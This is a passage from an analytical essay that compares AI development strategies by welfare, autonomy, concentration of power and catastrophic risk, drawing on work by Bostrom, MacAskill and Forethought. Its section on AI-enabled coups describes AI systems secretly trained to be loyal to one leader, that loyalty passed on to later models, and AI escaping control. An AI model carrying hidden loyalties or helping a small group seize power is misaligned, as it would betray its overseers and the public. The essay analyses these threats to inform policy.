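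Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, and he adds in a note on the online version that other important factors bear on which timeline is best overall. The paper is best read as a thorough treatment of one part of welfare, for people now alive. Counting everyone who might live later could change the answer completely.

### How quickly the benefits would arrive

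Jones and Bostrom both assume that the benefits begin as soon as society adopts AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt this. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think that how soon the benefits arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years.

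If they are right, a year's pause in AI development might delay cures by less than a year, because some cures would have been waiting for trials anyway. If each year of pausing delayed the benefits by only six months, Paced could take about three and a half years longer than Fast, instead of 1.7, before it lost its advantage in life-years.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to know how to make drug testing faster, and they criticise people who point to the trials without asking how to speed them up. Any reform that did so would make a pause more harmful, so their argument isn't simply one for going slowly. Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad range of defences against AI's dangers, with more effort on resilience, and they offer no single number for how well AI is going.

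### One probability of doom

Many people in AI use a single number, "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Ranking by p(doom) gives the order Single, Paced, Fast, the same as when safety takes priority over everything else.

People also mean different things by doom. Bostrom uses the term for human extinction caused by AI, or more generally for the expected share of people killed. Others include a permanent loss of human control. Someone who fears rule by a small group can count it as doom and treat it as exactly as bad as extinction, or leave it out and give it no weight.

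Expert surveys can collect more detail. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers were asked to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines reduced the results to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But about 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

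When researchers rate the future on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad, each combines the dimensions by a rule that nobody else sees. Two researchers might both expect a future in which everyone is rich and healthy and one company rules the world. If one called it extremely good and the other extremely bad, the survey would record a disagreement about what will happen, even though they differ only in how they value it.

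Turning the answers into a verdict also requires a value for each category. Suppose an expert gives these probabilities:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| Paced | 30% | 40% | 20% | 7% | 3% |

If the categories are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, Fast scores higher than Paced, 1.18 to 0.87. But extinction is surely more than twice as bad as a mildly bad outcome. If "extremely bad" is worth −20 instead, Paced scores higher, 0.33 to −0.08. The expert's probabilities are the same in both cases and don't determine which values to use.

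Asking about some dimensions separately would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's views on AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years and, separately, on how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form meaningful relationships and think creatively. Making difficult decisions is close to autonomy, and a panellist could expect AI to be good overall but bad for people's ability to make them. None of the separate questions was about who would hold power.

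### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

Jones, Bostrom and anyone who quotes a p(doom) need a probability of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify such a probability well enough for governments to act on it.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate because there is no record of similar events and no theory to make up for it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts and forecasting specialists spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI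 by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist put it at 0.38%.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse.

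They add that, to be legitimate, a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is low but not if it is high. These seem like fair points, because a government that allows Fast on the grounds that nobody can justify an estimate is acting as it would if the estimate were low.

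Still, Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against letting one estimate decide the matter. In Jones's model with γ at 1, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but never to start if it is 2%. Experts' risk estimates differ by much more than that.

### Who gains from the average

A total in one unit can also hide who gains and who loses. In Jones's simple model with γ = 2, a person with average consumption would choose to run the AI for 4.5 years. The same equations imply that someone who consumes half that much would run it for about 11 years, and someone who consumes twice that much would not run it at all. They can't each have the policy they prefer, because a catastrophe would kill all of them.

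Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and that giving extra weight to the worst off usually strengthens the case for speed. But this assumes that they would get the treatments. Suppose only one person in ten did, and everyone else kept their remaining 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would risk their lives and gain nothing. Who controls the technology therefore affects how to interpret the welfare figures, even for someone who doesn't object to concentrated power in itself.

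Counting expected deaths or life-years also makes a 10% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this equivalence, and that treating extinction as worse would lower the level of risk worth taking.

### When the number becomes a target

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that an AI system under strong pressure to maximise one value will tend to find loopholes that raise only the measured output. For example, the system might publish more papers without producing what its users wanted.

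Organisations can behave in the same way. If a regulator approved every model with an estimated risk of catastrophe below 3%, a company could get approval by making its model safer, but also by hiring more optimistic experts or arguing for a narrower definition of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that stating a high P(doom) has already become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal their commitment to the cause.

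The pressure is worse for whatever the unit leaves out. A government that promised to maximise life-years could meet its target while taking away people's say in how they live, without any of its published figures getting worse.

### Whether every choice implies a price

Putting a price on autonomy and the spread of power would bring them into the verdict too, but some people will refuse to name one, like the man in Raz's example who would not leave his spouse for a month for any sum. Leaving out their answers sets the price at zero, and treating the price as infinite turns autonomy into an absolute limit, but the people who refused may have meant neither. Self-government also belongs to people jointly, so the amount one voter would accept for her vote doesn't show what would compensate everyone for the loss of elections.

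Economists' standard reply is that every choice implies a price, so a government that picks Paced over Fast has set one even if it never calculated it. This is a stronger form of the case for writing weights down.

This is partly right, but a choice puts only a bound on how much people value something. During the Covid-19 pandemic, as Jones notes, the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $85,000 of GDP per person, that is $3,400 each. If the sacrifice removed the whole risk, Americans paid about $1.1 million for each death they prevented. A life was then worth at least $1.1 million to them, but it could have been worth $10 million. If the sacrifice removed only a tenth of the risk, the minimum rises to $11 million. Also, no single person chose the 4% loss, which resulted from millions of separate decisions to stay at home.

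The choice between Fast and Paced is also hard to interpret because all four dimensions change at once. Even if someone counts autonomy and spread of power the same as welfare and picks Paced over both rivals, her choices show only that avoiding a percentage point of catastrophic risk is worth between 7.5 and 60 points of welfare to her. If she instead counts autonomy and spread of power two and a half times as much as welfare, their gains alone make up for the 50 points of welfare she loses, and her choice of Paced over Fast doesn't show how much she minds the risk.

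More choices would narrow the range, but not necessarily to a single exchange rate. Someone who remains torn between two options after a small improvement to one of them may have no exact rate. Altman's refusal of a single laboratory sets only a lower bound on how much he values dispersed power. He might give it up for a very large gain in something else, or he might refuse to trade it at all.

So the defence is stronger as a claim about consistency. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they regulate pollution and road safety, and Jones uses the same figure to argue that the country is very likely spending too little on the dangers of AI. An official who disagrees has to identify the error in the calculation. She might argue that the true risk is nearer 0.1%, or that more money would hardly reduce it. In Jones's model, either could justify spending nothing, even if the value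 of a life stayed the same.

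## Multiplying survival by the quality of the future

Bostrom's life-years calculation counts only people alive today. In earlier work he counted everyone who might ever live, and arrived at a rule called "maxipok" that needs no exchange rates between the dimensions. He proposed that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

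### Why survival comes first

The rule depends on how long the future could be. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of the total value, while removing one percentage point of extinction risk would gain a hundredth, a million times as much. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that, for people who want the greatest total wellbeing and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

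Maxipok gives the same order as ranking by p(doom), with Single first, then Paced and Fast, unless rule by one project itself counts as a catastrophe. But Bostrom's argument also gives a reason to ignore the other three dimensions.

The reason is good when the alternative is delay, which removes only a tiny part of the future. It is weaker when the alternative is a lasting loss, such as a permanent loss of autonomy, which would make every one of the billion years worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If surviving without the government is worth 100, forming it has an expected value of 1 × 95 = 95 and refusing has an expected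 value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, so refusing is better, even though Maxipok recommends forming the government.

The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

*P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The action is *x*, and *b* is a baseline in which nobody takes it. For the world government, the change in survival is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the change in quality is worth 1 × −5 = −5.

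Maxipok counts only the change in survival, so it is reliable only if changes in quality are always comparatively small. That would be true if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and people could not bring about one in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if likely futures vary continuously in how good they are.

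### Whether surviving futures are nearly equal

One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to survive will gradually work out what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is best and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling. Hardly anyone would trade a guaranteed world of a hundred billion free, happy people living in peace for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. This suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor. A hellish future with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so futures would spread far below zero instead of gathering in two clusters.

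The best use of matter and energy could also be thousands of times better than almost any other. A future would then either contain a lot of that use or be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints at huge differences. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which hints at small ones. Even if the differences are huge, several groups may divide the resources of space. If the groups that pursue the best use control 30% of the resources, the future gets roughly 30% of the possible value, which is in neither cluster.

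A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, drew the opposite conclusion about division. The commenter argued that with a vast number of groups, good and bad choices would average out, so every surviving future would be worth about the same and survival would again be what mattered. This is right if the groups choose independently, but if they all inherit their values from the same few AI systems, one early decision could shift the average.

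The case for Maxipok would also be stronger if every effect short of extinction eventually faded. The paper argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system told to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself and check later versions against them, so it might enforce the same rules indefinitely.

Other commenters objected that maxipok can't be false because it is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom himself described it. One suggested that a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough, in which most lasting mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that rival governments could agree not to end the world far more easily than they could agree on which values to preserve. These are reasons to keep maxipok as a guide for people who have to act together, but they don't justify ignoring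 a difference in quality that an evaluator has already measured, like the one between Single and Paced.

### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, proposes that people who care about the long-term future should work on its quality as well as on survival. The formula is short:

expected value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

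*S*, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, giving an expected value of 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Improving *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

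In a product, the gain from raising one factor is proportional to the other. Raising flourishing by a percentage point therefore adds eight times as much value here as raising survival by a point, because survival is 80% likely but the future would reach only 10% of its potential.

The two factors may also be linked. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. Someone who learns that she has prevented a catastrophe should conclude that there is a 95% chance the world is badly run. The future she saved then has an expected value of only 1.9% of the best, about a fifth of what she might have assumed.

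None of this proves that quality is the better thing to work on. MacAskill says only that working on it is roughly as valuable as working on survival, because it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve *F*. Governments already have strong reasons to prevent extinction, since voters don't want to die. They face less pressure to improve *F*, because few voters are asking for good rules on issues such as the ownership of distant stars.

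### Why a product makes most futures fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for the low figure for *F* in the essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They think a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still lose most of its possible value through a single flaw. Its people might own and mistreat digital minds. They might all be happy and free but almost identical, or they might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

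A simple model of this treats value as a product of independent factors, each between 0 and 1. Ten factors at 0.8 give

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so a future that does fairly well on everything gets about a ninth of the possible value. To reach half of it, all ten factors would have to be at about 0.93. One very bad factor does similar damage. The essay multiplies six numbers, five of them between 0.87 and 0.99 and the other 0.03. Their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.021.

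Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw each factor at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The product of five such factors averages about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of outcomes scores about 0.48, while one better than 75% scores 0.034, about 7% as much.

The result depends heavily on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a forum post, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future could be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, which would make work on quality astronomically more important than work on survival. The post presents this as an implication that MacAskill understates, but it can equally be read as a reason to distrust the model, because nobody knows how to count the factors. Splitting "autonomy" into personal and political autonomy, each at 0.8, turns a factor of 0.8 into 0.64 without changing anything about the future.

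The result also depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about the other questions. If all five random factors always took the same value, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32.

The same post objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering animals across the galaxy. Moorhouse replied to a similar question in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill do not think such futures very unlikely or unimportant, and had set them aside to keep the argument focused. But negative values are hard to fit into the model. If a terrible feature scores −0.5, two such features multiply to +0.25. And if *F* as a whole is negative, raising the chance of survival makes things worse. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing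 Continued Human Survival*, treats it as an open question whether humanity's continued existence is desirable, citing humanity's treatment of animals.

Another participant in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but asked why anyone should aim at a target that society will probably miss. The participant suggested that it might be wiser to keep improving on the present. MacAskill's practical advice is similar. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and he wants society to reach a condition he calls "viatopia", with very low existential risk, many moral views flourishing and major decisions made after careful thought.

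Moorhouse also conceded that scoring futures as a fraction of the best possible future can mislead. A world that scores a hundred-thousandth could be far happier and freer than ours, even though the score makes it sound barren.

### Geometric means

Another way to combine the four scores for each of Fast, Single and Paced is to multiply them and take the fourth root of the product. The result, called the geometric mean, is also on a scale from 0 to 100.

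| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 55.8 |
| Single | 50 | 38.7 |
| Paced | 62.5 | 60.9 |

The order stays the same, but Single's score drops a long way because it has only 10 for spread of power. A geometric mean is always lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven, and it is zero if any score is zero. The option scoring 100, 100, 0 and 60, which beats Paced under equal weights, therefore has a geometric mean of 0.

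Whether that is an improvement depends on what zero stands for. If zero autonomy means that nobody decides anything for themselves, some people would say that good health can't redeem such a world. But the rule also gives 0 to an option with the worst score on everything, so it ranks being healthy and unfree no higher than being sick and unfree, though the former is surely better.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used this form since 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example, with scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The cube root of the product is 0.515, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.525.

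The index previously used the ordinary average, in which an extra 0.01 for health counts the same no matter how healthy a country already is. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez explains that his office at the UN dropped it because a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic has more reason than before to put health first, and the ordinary average can't reflect that. In a geometric mean, a dimension counts for more when a country does badly on it.

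The trade-offs therefore vary from place to place, sometimes with odd results. According to *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012), the new formula greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones. Where income is low, very little extra income is enough to offset a lost year of life. Critics put the gap between countries in this trade-off at 17,000 to 1. Rodríguez answered that the index measures what people can do, not what their lives are worth, and that extra income adds almost nothing to the abilities of people who are already rich. This is a fair defence of an index of capabilities, but not of a verdict on how well things are going overall.

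The trade-offs in the example vary too. One more point of spread of power is worth about 7 points of welfare in Single, where spread of power is only 10, but 1.5 points in Fast. This fits the view that spreading power matters most when power is already concentrated.

A technical advantage of the geometric mean is that doubling every option's score on one dimension doesn't change the ranking. Moving a scale's zero point can change it, however. If the safety scale reached zero at a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, Fast would win with 67.7 to Paced's 63.9. Multiplication therefore requires ratio scales, which three of the four dimensions don't have.

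Taking the root also matters, because ten factors at 0.8 have a product of 0.11 but a geometric mean of 0.8. Both formulas rank guaranteed futures in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. If value is the product, a 12% chance of the best future and an 88% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed 0.8 on every factor. If value is the geometric mean, the chance of the best future has to exceed 80%. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles of this kind, and they admit that the implications aren't intuitively obvious (they add that hoping a gamble happens is different from being entitled to take it). Someone who finds the 12% gamble appalling has to reject the claim that ten mild flaws destroy nine-tenths of a future's value, but she can still agree that one flaw may spoil it.

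### Letting risk enter as a probability

Catastrophic risk is already a probability, so it can enter the calculation without being converted to a safety score, as in MacAskill's formula. The average of the scores for welfare, autonomy and power concentration gives the quality of the future if there is no catastrophe. Multiplying that average by the probability of avoiding catastrophe gives the expected value.

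| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Average of the other three scores | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.93 | 70 | 65.1 |
| Single | 0.98 | 40 | 39.2 |
| Paced | 0.97 | 60 | 58.2 |

Fast now comes first. Its 7% risk lowered its score a lot on the safety scale, which ended at 10%, but here it removes only 7% of the value. Moving from Fast to Paced gains 0.04 × 70 = 2.8 through survival and loses 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 through quality.

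This treats a catastrophe as worth zero, which makes it exactly as bad as surviving with the lowest score on welfare, autonomy and spread of power. Many people would consider it far worse. If a catastrophe counts as minus *X*, the expected values become:

- Fast: 65.1 − 0.07*X*
- Single: 39.2 − 0.02*X*
- Paced: 58.2 − 0.03*X*

Paced overtakes Fast when *X* passes 6.9 ÷ 0.04 = 172.5. Single overtakes Paced only when *X* passes 19 ÷ 0.01 = 1,900.

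Choosing between two options can help someone find her own *X*. One is a future certain to have the lowest score on all three dimensions, and the other is a gamble between the highest scores and a catastrophe. If she would need at least a 63% chance of the highest scores to take the gamble, her *X* is about 172.5 and she should be nearly indifferent between Fast and Paced. If she would need 95%, her *X* is 1,900. Someone whose lowest welfare score means constant agony might prefer the catastrophe to the certain future, which would make her *X* negative.

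Subtracting *X* for a catastrophe gives the same ranking as adding *X* to every surviving future, so choosing *X* amounts to deciding where zero belongs on the quality scale. With *X* at 1,900, the three surviving futures are worth 1,970, 1,940 and 1,960 more than a catastrophe, so they differ by less than 2%. This is a small example of Dichotomy, and the formula agrees with maxipok at this and any higher *X*. At *X* = 500 it disagrees with maxipok and puts Paced first with 43.2, against 30.1 for Fast and 29.2 for Single.

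We can therefore state most of the argument between people who put survival first and people who put quality first as a disagreement about *X*. Someone who says extinction is "infinitely worse" than a bad future has chosen maxipok, and should be willing to accept Single to reduce risk by one percentage point.

### Whether one scale can rank all futures

Every version of the formula needs a number for the quality of each future. Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, doubts that such numbers exist. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are among the most important things about what we do now.)

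Yeoh compares a programme that would end global poverty within a generation with one that has a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction. Multiplying 0.1% by trillions of future lives makes the second look overwhelmingly better. Drawing partly on Chang, Yeoh argues that if the two programmes are on a par, a person may rationally choose either, according to the values she commits to.

The rest comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who argues that "better than" can be circular. Compared with a world of one billion people with excellent lives, a world of two billion with slightly worse lives may seem better, and a world of three billion with slightly worse lives again may seem better than that. But after enough steps, the lives are so much worse that the first world seems better than the last. No set of numbers can represent these judgements, because each world would need a higher number than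 the one before it, and the first would need a higher number than the last. Many philosophers conclude that one of the judgements is mistaken. Yeoh gives Temkin's strong version a 20% chance of being right.

Temkin also thinks an outcome's value can depend on what people compare it with. If so, Paced might have one value when compared only with Fast and another when compared with every possible future of the galaxy, so there would be no fixed *F*.

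This problem affects MacAskill less than the word "scale" suggests. His formula doesn't reduce everything to welfare, and autonomy or diversity can be factors in the product. It does require that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption and say that views rejecting it need not be unreasonable, but they leave those views aside. The figure of 36 therefore has no clear meaning for anyone who holds such a view.

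Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a different difficulty, taken from Karl Popper. People cannot know today what they will only discover later, including which ways of life will prove worth living, so any ranking of distant futures assumes knowledge that nobody has. Aiming for viatopia partly answers this, since it leaves those discoveries to later generations. But viatopia has several parts too, and somebody would still have to judge whether a society with more moral diversity and more existential risk was closer to it than a society with less of both.

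Yeoh still wants us to consider the long term. He recommends meeting a minimum level of duty to people alive now, respecting moral constraints, and spreading the remaining effort over several ways of reducing the worst risks. This approach gives up the single total but still allows some comparisons. If two options led to equally good futures, the one with the lower risk of catastrophe would be better on almost any view. But Fast and Paced don't lead to equally good futures. If the worlds they lead to are on a par, raising the chance of survival by four percentage points may not be enough to make Paced the better choice, just as ten dollars wasn't enough to settle the choice between two careers.

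## Counting concentrated power as a catastrophe or as a separate loss

The risks of catastrophe in the example (7% for Fast, 2% for Single and 3% for Paced) do not include the chance that a small group gains power over everyone else and keeps it for good, which many people would call a catastrophe. This would be a form of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes permanent or nearly so. The example counts this outcome only in the scores for spread of power. An evaluator could instead add its probability to the risk of catastrophe, which would change Single from the safest option to the most dangerous.

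### How a small group could seize power

Seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. They describe three ways in which it could help a small group:

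- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him, even when his orders are illegal.
- The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build, and an army might deploy the models without knowing.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, and no opponent could match it.

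They want developers to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, give several institutions access to the most capable ones, and train the systems to refuse to help with coups.

The argument depends on AI replacing enough of the people who could refuse to take part. If human soldiers still controlled most of an army's weapons, their ability to refuse would still offer much of its old protection, although better strategy and hacking could help plotters get around it.

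Suppose the chance of lock-in is 10% under Single, 2% under Fast and 1% under Paced, which are invented numbers like the others in this example. The chance is highest under Single because nobody outside the project has comparable systems. Fast still has some chance of lock-in because one of the racers might pull far ahead.

### Losing influence without a seizure

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in roughly the following steps:

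1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Voting and consumer choice help to keep them in line. So does their need for people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes, work and military service has a reason to educate them and listen to them.
3. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the need for people shrinks, and so does their influence.
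4. Companies and states that insist on keeping people in charge lose out to those that don't.
5. The losses spread. Companies can use profits from AI to influence politics, for example. If the state shares out those profits instead, citizens come to depend on the state while it no longer depends on them.
6. In the end people can't influence what happens, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

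Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, so an economy that hardly needed workers would be new. Their closest precedent is the "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. The comparison supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one.

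*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption needs support, because mass unemployment might lead voters to stop the progress while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make stopping hard, since a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind the others.

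Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford food, land and energy. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what the economy and the state do. They regard even the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also lists gradual disempowerment among catastrophic risks, although it describes a path through the loss of jobs and autonomy.

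Relative disempowerment would score well on welfare and badly on autonomy. The score for spread of power might not reflect it at all, because power could pass to AI systems without any person, company or state gaining it. Counting it as a loss of autonomy implies that enough welfare could make up for it, which Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reject.

### One project or several

The clearest case of a trade-off between safety and keeping power dispersed is whether a single project should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the case for one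 project with the case for several.

The main argument for a single project is that competing projects have a reason to neglect safety and to continue when they ought to pause. A single Western project would have no Western competitor. It might also be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security. Each extra project is also another chance for somebody to build an AI system that escapes control.

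But centralising might improve safety only a little. Governments could regulate a race between companies. Rivals expose one another's failings and can compete to look responsible. China might respond to a single Western project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) put the danger from racing between states first. A country that races may be overtaken anyway, set off a war, or build an AI nobody can control. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the US to avoid provoking it. If they are right, a national project set up to win the race could raise the risk that people hope centralising AI development would lower.

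The effect on power is easier to predict. According to Forethought, a single project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would be weaker relative to it. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. These changes would make a coup easier and secret loyalties harder to detect.

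Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power. That guess assumes that the gain in safety would be small, and its authors put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. They acknowledge that the danger of AI takeover could outweigh the danger from concentrated power, though they doubt it and have not modelled the trade-off. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

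A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a monopoly, as long as no single country controls it. A monopoly would let the developer pause at the most dangerous point, even if only for a few months. Under its proposal, the US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The leaders of every founding country could use switches to shut down the data centres. The note still lists concentrated power among its main hesitations. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice.

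Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how a US government project could be made safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She recommends a board with legal power to block key decisions, protected ways for staff to dissent, and plans in case insiders try to seize power. She treats concentrated power as one more risk for the project to manage. Forethought shares the obvious worry that a project with enough power could ignore its own safeguards.

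People can also disagree about which arrangement concentrates power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI out of the hands of "oligarchs". The R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes political control of AI. Nationalising the companies would transfer power from their owners to a government, so whether it spreads power depends on how well voters and courts can restrain that government.

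### Adding lock-in to the risk of catastrophe

If lock-in counts as a catastrophe, the risks in the example change as follows.

| | Other catastrophes | Lock-in | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| Single | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Paced | 3% | 1% | 4% |

Adding the two figures assumes that the two outcomes cannot both happen. Single has the lowest risk in the first column and the highest in the last. It now exceeds the earlier 5% limit, and no option meets the 2.5% limit.

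The total treats lock-in as exactly as bad as the other catastrophes, which is a large assumption. Suppose it is only a fraction *s* as bad. The totals are then:

- Fast: 7 + 2*s*
- Single: 2 + 10*s*
- Paced: 3 + *s*

Single remains the safest as long as *s* is below 1/9, and is the most dangerous only when *s* is above 5/8. A stable regime that made the future 5% worse, like the world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, would leave Single in first place. A tyranny worse than extinction would have an *s* above 1. Whether lock-in counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how bad that group's rule would be.

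Gradual disempowerment could change the order again. Competition drives it, so the risk is probably highest under Fast. If someone also counts it as a catastrophe, and thinks it is over three percentage points more likely under Fast than under Single, Fast becomes the most dangerous option.

If the evaluator gave Single only 10 for spread of power because she feared permanent rule by a small group, keeping that score after moving lock-in into the risk of catastrophe would count the same loss twice. This error can reverse a ranking, for example under the earlier weights that favour welfare (0.55 for welfare and 0.15 for each of the others). A total risk of 12% gives Single a safety score of −20, and a total risk of 4% gives Paced 60.

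| How lock-in counts | Single | Paced |
|---|---|---|
| In the score for spread of power only | 58 | 53.5 |
| In the risk of catastrophe only | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| In both | 43 | 52 |

Counting lock-in once puts Single ahead or level, depending on where it goes. Counting it twice puts Paced well ahead.

### A list of aims without a formula

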